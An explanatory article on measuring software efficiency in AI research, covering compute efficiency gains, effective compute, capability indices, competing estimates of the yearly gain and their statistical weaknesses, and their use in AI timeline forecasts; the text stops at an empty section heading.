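# Software efficiency as a measure of progress in AI research: definition, measurement, limits and prospects to the end of 2027

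## What software efficiency means

Software efficiency is how much capability an artificial intelligence (AI) developer gets from a given amount of computation. It rises when researchers find better algorithms, assemble better training data or improve how they train models. Many papers call its growth "algorithmic progress". According to a post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that name is something of a misnomer because better data may account for most of the growth. Researchers measure the growth by estimating how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result. Forecasters use this measure to gauge how fast AI research is advancing, and models of self-accelerating AI research depend on it.

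### Compute, capability and the shift between curves

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, compares the output with the desired one and slightly adjusts the parameters, many billions of times. This process consists of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

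Capability rises with training compute in a fairly regular way. Language models' error in predicting text falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. Kaplan and McCandlish showed this in 2020 over several orders of magnitude. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) pointed out that such laws make it possible to estimate how much an old method would have to be scaled up to match a new one.

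To picture this, put training compute on the horizontal axis of a graph, on a logarithmic scale, so that each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Put capability on the vertical axis. Train one method at several sizes and mark the score of each run. In the simplest picture the marks lie on a straight line that climbs to the right. (If the vertical axis shows the percentage score on a single test, the line bends into an S, because nobody can score below 0 or above 100.)

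Now a researcher improves the method, for instance by filtering poor text out of the training data. Every score becomes reachable with less compute, and the whole line moves to the left. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the saving. The vertical distance is the extra capability that the new method gives on an unchanged budget. Two definitions follow:

- Compute efficiency gain = training compute that the older method needs for a given capability ÷ training compute that the newer method needs for the same capability.
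- Effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain.

The older method in the first definition is the reference method. Suppose it needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a new method reaches the same score with 2×10^24. The gain is 10^25 ÷ (2×10^24) = 5. If the developer then uses the full 10^25 FLOP on a run with the new method, that run counts as 5×10^25 effective FLOP, because the reference method would have needed that much to match its score. Gains multiply, so if a third method needs half as much compute as the second, its gain over the reference method is 5 × 2 = 10.

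Anyone who has the two training runs in this example can check the factor of 5. But the 5×10^25 describes a hypothetical run with the old method, so one has to specify what that run would have involved. Hernandez and Brown allowed for more compute, the extra parameters that come with it, enough extra data to avoid overfitting, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first tried to imagine what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge computer, but dropped the idea because no one could observe that. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the post that accompanied their paper, compared the adjustment to inflation, because a FLOP achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar buys different amounts in different years.

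### Where the measure came from

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI tried to measure the part of AI progress that hardware trends do not explain. Machine learning researchers usually report progress as records, such as an image classifier that beats the previous best by a percentage point, regardless of the resources used. These records are hard to combine because they come in different units, the underlying problems have no common measure of difficulty, and a gain of five points represents much more progress near the top of a scale than lower down. Most papers also leave it unclear how much of an improvement came from the method and how much from extra computation. Tests also stop being useful sooner than they used to, because machines reach human level on them faster. By Hernandez and Brown's count, this took 15 years for the handwritten digits of MNIST, seven years for the photographs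 of ImageNet and nine months for the language test GLUE.

Computer scientists avoid most of this trouble when they compare sorting algorithms, because they fix the task and measure the resources each algorithm uses. Hernandez and Brown did the same with neural networks by fixing the level of performance and measuring the compute needed to reach it. Their target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet achieved by AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. They trained a series of later networks, mostly from open-source code and with little tuning, and noted when each one matched AlexNet. They calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per training image by the number of images in one pass through the data (an epoch) and by the number of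 epochs.

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which corresponds to efficiency doubling every 16 months, or growing roughly 1.7 times a year. Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half the operations per epoch. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but more than twice the operations in each, for a net gain of 4.3 times.

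The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown reported is best read as a rough magnitude, because it depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet, the reference method, trained for 90 epochs but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. Had its developers stopped there, the reported gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets the size of each parameter adjustment. This small change often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two to four times without meaningfully affecting their final accuracy.

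In "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made two choices that shaped how later forecasters used the measure. They counted the compute needed to train a model but not to run it, because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the cost of running them. They also measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), because arithmetic had limited their own research more often than memory or communication between chips. They hoped the result would help policymakers and others decide how much money and attention AI deserves, and would give credit to advances made with little compute. OpenAI added that efficiency gains speed up later research, because researchers can run more experiments when each one needs less compute.

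The same post named other measures of progress. The dollar cost of training is usually what institutions ultimately care about. Sample efficiency, how little data a method needs, matters most where data are scarce. Shorter training times, measured in hours, also speed up research. Inference efficiency, the saving in computation when people use a finished model, matters mainly for economic reasons. ShuffleNet, another image classifier, matched AlexNet after five years with 18 times less inference compute. That pace is close to that of training efficiency, though Hernandez and Brown had far fewer data points for it.

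Their paper also contains an early estimate of growth in effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. They multiplied this by a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called the estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low. In translation, a newer method had cut the compute needed for a fixed score by a factor of 61 in three years.

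A more fundamental reason to think the estimate is too low is that the method measures only catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. It misses AlexNet's own contribution, since no earlier system could serve as a comparison. Hernandez and Brown gave the example of the board game Go, where scaling up an older method to the level of AlphaGo, the system that mastered the game, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Frontier progress, the gain at the highest capability and the largest runs of the day, may therefore be much faster than catch-up progress on an old test.

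### Chips, budgets and hardware use

A developer can get a more capable model without any gain in software efficiency. A chip that does twice as many operations per dollar doubles the training compute that a budget buys. A bigger budget has the same effect. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at four times a year, and its spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. If engineers keep their chips busy 60% of the time instead of 40%, they also get 50% more operations from the same machines in the same hours. These changes all add training compute, so they move the developer to the right along an existing curve of capability against training compute. Software efficiency improves when better algorithms, data or training methods shift that curve.

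Software efficiency, despite its name, does not include gains from code that makes a chip run faster. Such code raises the number of operations per second but does not change the number needed to reach a given capability. Hernandez and Brown excluded these gains and those from less precise arithmetic.

Dollar costs combine all of these factors. In DawnBench, a public contest, entrants cut the price of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The FLOP needed for that accuracy fell by a factor of only 10 over about four years. Using price to measure research progress would therefore have credited algorithms with the work of chip designers, cloud companies and performance engineers.

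Effective compute is real compute multiplied by software efficiency. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a breakdown from Epoch AI's figures in which spending, the price of a FLOP and the length of training runs together raise real compute by a factor of 3.6 a year. Software efficiency grows by a factor of 3.0 a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 (the factors are rounded). The 3.0 is one of several competing estimates, all with wide error bars.

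### What stands in for capability

So far "capability" has meant a score on some test, but any one test is useful for only a limited time. A model from 2019 and a model from 2022 may both score zero on a hard mathematics benchmark, and two recent models may both get full marks on an easy one. In either case, we can't tell from the scores which model is better. A capabilities index addresses this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

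Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models had obtained on 38 benchmarks. They borrowed from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

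where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should get 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its own index, the ECI, two benchmarks share a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in slope, so a model at 140 should score 39% on the shallower one and 25% on the steeper one. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that took both.

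The ECI scale is arbitrary in the same way as a temperature scale, since it could be shifted or stretched and still fit the data equally well. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An index point therefore does not measure compute by itself. To calculate a gain in compute efficiency, a researcher finds an older and a newer model with the same ECI score and divides the older model's training compute by the newer model's. The index is calculated without using release dates or compute, so any relationship between the index and compute must come from the models themselves.

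Ho and colleagues compared their index with a measure outside the benchmarks, the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. The fit between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 0.62. This is decent support for using the index as a summary. It does not show that capability is one thing, and Ho and colleagues say it is not; they chose a single number for its simplicity.

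### What the single number assumes

To describe a better method by one gain, with no further qualification, one has to make four assumptions.

- The old and new curves are parallel. The factor of 5 in the worked example came from one score, and the figure of 5×10^25 effective FLOP holds only if the factor is still 5 at a higher score.
- A single scale captures capability, so that a method has the same gain whether the task is writing code or translating poetry.
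- There is one reference method, trained in one agreed way, and every gain in a series goes back to it.
- The count includes all the compute that produced the capability. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, and they usually count the small model's compute only.

### Why forecasters adopted it

Algorithms and data, unlike chips and budgets, don't come with units, so research is awkward to include in a forecast. Forecasters can solve this by expressing a better method as the compute it saves. Research then has the same unit as hardware and spending, and they can multiply the three growth rates. In such a model, software efficiency is the output of AI research.

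The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using the human brain and its evolution as reference points. Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking bioanchors*, gives a median of about 10^28 FLOP for her hypothesis based on one human lifetime of brain activity, and about 10^41 FLOP for the one based on the whole evolution of nervous systems. Cotra then asked when a developer could afford that much compute, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. Her median estimate was 2050.

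Other forecasters adopted the method, including Tom Davidson in his takeoff model and Epoch AI in its GATE model, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Davidson's model also accounts for AI contributing to the research that improves AI, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043 in Astral Codex Ten's comparison.

Cotra's forecasts for spending and chip prices were close to what happened. Her weak point was the growth rate of software efficiency, on which she said at the time that she had spent less effort than on any other main component. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling, but slowed it to a doubling every two to three years, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test such as ImageNet but not for a transformative model that did not yet exist. Her estimate came to about 30% a year. Astral Codex Ten compares this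 with Epoch AI's figure of 200% a year, which is the threefold growth in the breakdown above.

Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 14, and threefold annual growth multiplies it by about 59,000. These differ by more than three and a half powers of ten, which is enough to move the forecast by years but small compared with the thirteen powers of ten between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of test, saying that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve and that progress is faster on hard tasks. The choice of test explains about half of the error. Efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months with threefold annual growth, every 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's estimate, and about every 32 months in Cotra's. The test therefore roughly doubled the estimated doubling time, and Cotra's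 adjustment roughly doubled it again. Hernandez and Brown had argued that their estimate of the growth rate was more likely too low than too high, but Cotra lowered it.

Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's date was twenty years too late overall. An Epoch AI newsletter post credits him with the point that her underestimate of software progress may have made her median more than a decade too late. Both writers compare her date with newer forecasts, some of which also rest on effective compute.

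## Estimating the yearly rate from published models

Many forecasts assume that software efficiency triples each year. Researchers estimated this rate from models that companies and universities had already released, by working out how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability fell. Statisticians call such estimates observational because the researchers trained few or none of the models themselves and did not decide who trained what. For each model, the researcher needs the release date, the training compute and a measure of capability, such as a benchmark score or a capabilities index. The release date is usually public, but the training compute has to be calculated.

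A common rule is that training compute ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads in training. A model with 10 billion parameters that reads 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers of freely downloadable models often publish both numbers, but the companies behind the best-known commercial models mostly publish neither, so outsiders have to guess.

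Researchers can estimate a yearly rate from these facts by tracking one capability level over time or by fitting an equation to all the models at once.

### Following one capability level

This method carries over the logic of the AlexNet comparison. The researcher

1. chooses a capability level, for instance a score of 40 on some index;
2. finds the first model that reached it and notes its training compute;
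3. moves forward in time and keeps each later model that reached the level with less compute than any model before it;
4. plots the logarithm of compute against release date for these models and fits a straight line.

The slope of the line gives the yearly rate. If the line falls by one power of ten a year, the compute needed to reach that level shrinks tenfold a year. Some researchers report a halving time instead. A halving time of h months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so halving every six months means a fourfold reduction each year.

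*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tracks the training compute needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. Among models from major developers, the first to reach that score was Google's Flan UL2, with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less. When models from small developers are included, the reduction rises to nearly 8,000-fold. The estimate can change this much because the method uses only the models that reached the score with the least compute.

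Aaron Scher applied the method in 2025 to models from 2023 to 2025. He took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (at the time an average of ten benchmarks), set a threshold at every fifth point of the index, and fitted a line for each threshold. The median slope was 1.21 powers of ten, or 16×, a year. He also calculated an average giving more weight to the thresholds he trusted more. This was 1.76 powers of ten, or 57×, a year, which he rounded to a headline figure of 60×.

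Each line in Scher's main analysis was fitted to at most eight models, and the rates for individual thresholds ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. According to Epoch AI, Scher considered other evidence alongside the headline figure and arrived at an overall estimate of 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues did much the same with their own index, as a check on their main result. They divided its scale into overlapping bands and looked for models that reached each band with less and less compute. Ten bands had enough models to fit a line. The estimated yearly reductions in compute ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×, and Ho and colleagues called the method quite unreliable.

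They also gave an example of how this method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and had used roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through these two models implies that the compute needed for that performance fell fivefold in a month, which would be a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. It is implausible that training methods improved that fast. More likely, xAI had simply used more compute than OpenAI for a similar result.

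### Fitting one equation to many models

The alternative is to use all the models, including those that set no record. The researcher fits an equation that links capability to compute and time, then calculates the rate from the fitted values. Economists measure productivity in a similar way, by working out how much of the growth in output comes from extra labour and capital and attributing the rest to technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws this parallel, treating software progress as the growth in capability that extra compute does not explain.

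This approach does not require choosing a threshold, since the equation in effect averages over all of them. But in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho pointed out that it needs a lot of data and relies on a scaling law that is unlikely to hold exactly.

Erdil and Besiroglu introduced the approach in 2022 with image classifiers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance on ImageNet halves every 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year, compared with the 1.7× that Hernandez and Brown found for AlexNet's successors on the same test.

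#### The 2024 estimate for language models

The figure of 3× a year goes back to a 2024 paper. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, on three standard collections of text. They started from a known scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become. The other two terms shrink as the parameter count N and the token count D grow, and A, B, α and β are constants. They also assumed that research makes each parameter and each token more useful every year. After t years, N parameters are equivalent to N × e^(g_N × t) parameters at the start, and D tokens are equivalent to D × e^(g_D × t). They then estimated the growth rates g_N and g_D that best fit the 231 losses. Compute is proportional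 to N × D, so better methods alone make effective compute grow at the rate g_N + g_D.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation. Together, these gave a halving time of about 8 months, or roughly 3× a year, with an interval from about 2 months (64× a year) to 22 months (1.5× a year). Their preferred version alone gave 6.1 months, or nearly 4× a year.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because its data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first and general stage of training. Extrapolating the estimate over long periods is also risky. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but the paper's data contain no direct example of a gain even half that size.

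#### The capabilities-index estimate

In 2025 Ho and colleagues replaced the loss with their capabilities index and used a simpler equation:

C_m = k × log F_m + b

C_m is the capability of model m, F_m is its training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute. The term b represents the quality of the algorithms and data, so of two models with equal compute, the one with the higher b is more capable.

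The paper first estimates k, which requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. It identifies three suitable families with four models each: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k is 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 points. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the paper's scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

Next they calculated b for the other models by subtracting k × log F_m from each model's capability, and tracked it over time. Among the most capable models of each period, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of Δb raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(Δb/k). For one year, that factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

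The frontier of the index rose by about 0.55 points a year in total, which allows a rough cross-check. If better software accounts for 0.30 points of this, the remaining 0.25 must come from compute, which at k = 0.168 would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. This agreement is only mild support, because the two parts of the sum come from somewhat different sets of models.

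The main weakness of this estimate is its sensitivity to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives k = 0.12 and 20× a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low value for Llama 3.1 and could not explain it, but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three model families, the intervals run from 1× to 50× a year.

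They also estimated k from the slope through all models with known compute, regardless of recipe, which gave k = 0.22 and only 2.7× a year. This is probably too low, because later models have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the gain from better methods. Estimating the effects of compute and release date together in one regression gave 20× a year, with a 95% interval from 7× to 40×, but compute and date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. The same index therefore gives rates from 2.7× to 20×, depending on how the researchers estimated the slope.

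#### Two further regressions

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also fitted a statistical model. According to Epoch AI, they estimated 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 2× to 40×.

Mertens and colleagues had far more data, with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's MMLU-Pro score to its compute, its developer and one of three release periods. The gain shared by all developers was 7.5-fold from the first period to the last. They give no yearly rate, but the midpoints of those two periods are about 19 months apart, which implies around 3.5× a year.

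That conversion hides the odd fact that the whole gain falls between the first period and the second. Their regression shows no shared gain between the second period and the third, which began in July 2024. Part of the reason may be that Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that raised the frontier of Ho and colleagues' index after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

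### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

One can also estimate the rate from a single pair of models. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The difference in score must therefore come from something other than the amount of training compute.

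Converting the difference in score into a compute efficiency gain requires knowing how much compute the GPT-3 recipe would have needed to match the newer score. Epoch AI estimates this from the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Spread over the years between the two releases, the estimated gain is 2× to 5× a year.

An efficiency gain of 2× a year compounds to about 30-fold over five years, and 5× a year to about 3,000-fold. GPT-3 took on the order of 10^23 FLOP to train, so its recipe would have needed roughly 3×10^24 to 3×10^26 FLOP to match a model trained five years later with GPT-3's compute. Even with compute held equal, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 100.

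This estimate of the gain is probably too low. OpenAI improved its methods between one GPT model and the next, so the line through those models is steeper than the line for the GPT-3 recipe alone would be, which makes the estimated gain smaller. However, gpt-oss-20b may owe part of its score to reasoning at the time of use, which is not part of training compute. The pair is still useful evidence that the gain is large, because that conclusion doesn't depend on an estimated trend in compute.

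### The estimates side by side

| Source | Data and method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image classifiers; fitted equation | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only; fitted equation | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main result | Capabilities index; slope from 12 Llama models | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
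| Same paper, regression | Capabilities index; compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same paper, direct comparison | Ten capability bands | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |
| Scher (2025) | Models from 2023–2025; fixed capability levels | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2× to 200× (80%), around his own estimate of 20× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Fitted equation | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
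| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | 809 models without reasoning; regression with developer effects | About 3.5×, converted from 7.5× over the study | No yearly interval |
| Epoch AI (2026), one pair | GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2× to 5× | None |
| Epoch AI (2026), Anson Ho's guess | All of training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The last row is a judgement Ho made after reviewing the literature. He concluded that the gain is several-fold a year but that the evidence does not justify naming a particular number with confidence, and he said his guess of 10× might be different on another day. The guess is higher than the 3× he had helped to establish, partly because he wanted to include post-training, which most of the studies capture badly.

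The rows are not independent. Ho contributed to most of the language-model estimates, and both Scher and the 2025 paper relied on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, so an error in that database would affect several rows at once. Still, nearly all the central estimates are 3× or more even though the methods have different weaknesses, which supports the view that progress is fast.

Much of the 2026 literature still cites the older numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, quotes the 2024 language-model estimate as a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval converts to about 1.8× to 6.3× a year. It matches the safety report's range and is far narrower than the 1.5× to 64× in the table. According to Epoch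 AI, the wider interval comes from a later calculation with updated data.

The October paper also lists a rate from 2025 based on prices. After adjustment for cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) for models that anyone can download. This rate measures the cost of using a model, which can change at a different rate from the compute needed to train one.

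### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Scher's 60× and the 2024 paper's 3× differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. That rate matters to regulators because if a law covers only training runs above some number of FLOP, the government has to lower the number as efficiency improves, and eventually a dangerous model might be trainable on a few unmonitored chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites rates from 3× to 60× a year.

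Forecasting the most capable systems requires the rate of frontier progress, which is the efficiency gain in the leading developers' largest training runs. This rate is much harder to observe than the rate of catch-up progress, which compares two models that both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how an old method would have performed at a size at which nobody ever trained it.

Either catch-up progress or progress at the frontier could be faster. Followers know that the goal can be reached and often know roughly how the leader reached it. They may also be able to train on the leader's output. These advantages speed up catch-up progress. But if extra compute brings ever smaller improvements at the top, the gain at the frontier could be larger, as in Hernandez and Brown's example of Go. The fitted equations cannot show which is faster, because they are based on the assumption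 that the gain is the same at every level.

Mertens and colleagues offer some evidence of how much the two situations differ. By their figures, compute grew about 5,000-fold between the best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, which would have been enough on its own to explain the entire rise in the MMLU-Pro score. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques added comparatively little. At the modest 15% level, however, these two sources explain how a model could match an older one with a fiftieth of the compute.

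The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues took compute figures for proprietary models from a website that estimates them. In their regression, a tenfold change in compute corresponds to a change of 0.79 on their score scale, compared with a total rise of 2.5. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, the contribution they attribute to compute would fall by about a quarter. They repeated the analysis without the website's figures for proprietary models and still found that compute was the main driver.

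#### Did two inefficient models produce Scher's result?

One critic of Scher argued that his high rates were an artefact of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many in the field believe that Meta and xAI made up for weaker methods on these models with a great deal of compute. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, the trend line starts at too much compute, and the next developer to reach the threshold with ordinary methods appears to have made a huge advance. The critic suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

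Scher had already removed the record-setting models one at a time and recalculated each slope. Llama 3.1 405B mattered at only one threshold, and Grok 3 had more influence there. Without Grok 3, the line for that threshold still fell by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. In reply, Scher also removed both models from the whole analysis, which lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×.

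The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but noted that a drop from 57× to 44× was large for what was probably the effect of one model. Scher granted that missing data could cause the same kind of error. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level earlier, perhaps with less compute, but it could not be included in the analysis without a good compute estimate. Their forecasts for the following year were fairly close. Scher expected the compute needed for a fixed score to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold.

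After the exchange, the median of 16× is better supported than the headline weighted average. Removing any single model barely changes the median, whereas the weighted average includes a threshold with a rate of 30,000× a year.

### Missing compute figures, few models and tuned tests

Many of the most important models are missing from the data because their developers did not disclose the compute used, and the figures for others are unreliable for the same reason. Errors do not cancel out when a researcher tracks the model that used the least compute at each capability level. A model whose compute is listed as ten times too high usually fails to set a record and is left out, while one listed as ten times too low sets a record and lowers the trend line. In an early version of Scher's analysis, a couple of wrong entries raised the estimate to around 200× a year before he found and corrected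 them by hand.

Fewer models are usable than the databases contain. The 2025 paper covers 179 models, but the crucial slope k comes from twelve of them, all made by Meta. Scher objected that Ho and colleagues had put their direct comparison in an appendix, even though it drew on more models than the main estimate did. But more models would not help much if a few records still set each line. Neither approach has enough data to estimate the rate to within a factor of two or three.

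Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises scores faster than general ability and makes the estimated gain in efficiency too high. Ho and colleagues tested for this by sorting benchmarks from 2024 and later by whether any leading developer had ever published a score on them, since developers have more reason to optimise for tests they advertise. When they fitted the index to each group separately, models came out 0.12 points higher on the advertised tests. This difference may be due to chance, because random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37.

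If the difference of 0.12 points is real, it corresponds to a factor of two in compute at k = 0.168. A single factor of two cannot explain a sixfold gain every year unless the tuning also gets stronger each year. Developers may train on tasks that resemble the unadvertised benchmarks without aiming at any of them, and the test would not detect this. Epoch AI's Ho is only slightly more sceptical of high rates because of this problem, since models do carry over some of what they learn to new tasks.

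### When laboratories differ on the same date

The most serious criticism concerns the 2024 equation's assumption that software quality depends only on the date, which implies that every laboratory has equally good methods on a given day. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this is hard to believe, because it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university group all trained equally efficiently in 2025.

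Such differences would do little harm if they had nothing to do with how much compute each laboratory uses. But laboratories choose their budgets after they have seen how well their methods work. Whitfill simplified the equation to show what follows, keeping only the data term and treating the model as very large:

ln(loss) = constant − β × (ln D + g × t + ε)

D is again the number of tokens and t the time in years. The rate of progress is g, and β measures how much extra data reduces the loss. The new term ε is a laboratory's advantage over the average laboratory of its time. The researcher cannot observe ε, so has to fit the equation without it.

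A laboratory with excellent methods may need little data to produce a leading model, while a rival with poor methods uses ten times as much data to produce one that is about equally good. To a researcher who does not know that their methods differ, the tenfold increase in data seems to have achieved almost nothing, so the fitted β is too small. The rate g is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β that is too small makes g too large. If data appear nearly useless, matching one year of research would seem to require a vast amount of them.

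The error can also go the other way. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. The fit then attributes some of the benefit of good methods to extra data, so β is too large and the estimated rate of progress is too low. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between good methods and large datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

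His factor of nine comes from comparing two values of β. Experiments that hold the method fixed and vary the amount of data give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 paper has about 0.04. If selection explains the whole gap, the true growth rate is roughly a ninth of the published one. The factor applies to the exponent, not to the 3× itself, so efficiency would double every six years instead of every eight months, which is growth of about 13% a year.

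Whitfill called this a first pass and said that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data. Growth of 13% a year is also hard to reconcile with the comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. It would give less than a twofold gain over five years, but gpt-oss-20b did substantially better than GPT-3 with the same compute. That comparison includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out, so pre-training efficiency could still have grown that slowly, but software efficiency as a whole probably has not.

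Mertens and colleagues confirmed Whitfill's premise with a regression that allowed each major developer its own level of efficiency. The differences were large. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Adding a term for each developer removes the part of the bias that comes from lasting differences between companies. It cannot remove the part that comes from differences between models from the same company, which were also large. A model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th.

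Their estimate of shared progress depends on which laboratories are in the sample. It is 7.5-fold over the study period when all 809 models are included. For the 122 models from major developers alone, their regression coefficients imply about 2.2-fold, with an uncertainty range that includes no progress. Some of the gain in the full sample may therefore reflect small developers catching up with methods that the large ones already had.

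More observations of the same kind would not remove the selection problem, because laboratories would still choose how much compute to use. Whitfill suggests looking for an event that changed how much compute some laboratories had without changing their methods. A chip shortage that hit some companies harder than others might work. He also proposes an experiment in which the researcher sets both the method and the amount of compute.

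## Why the gain depends on the size of the training run

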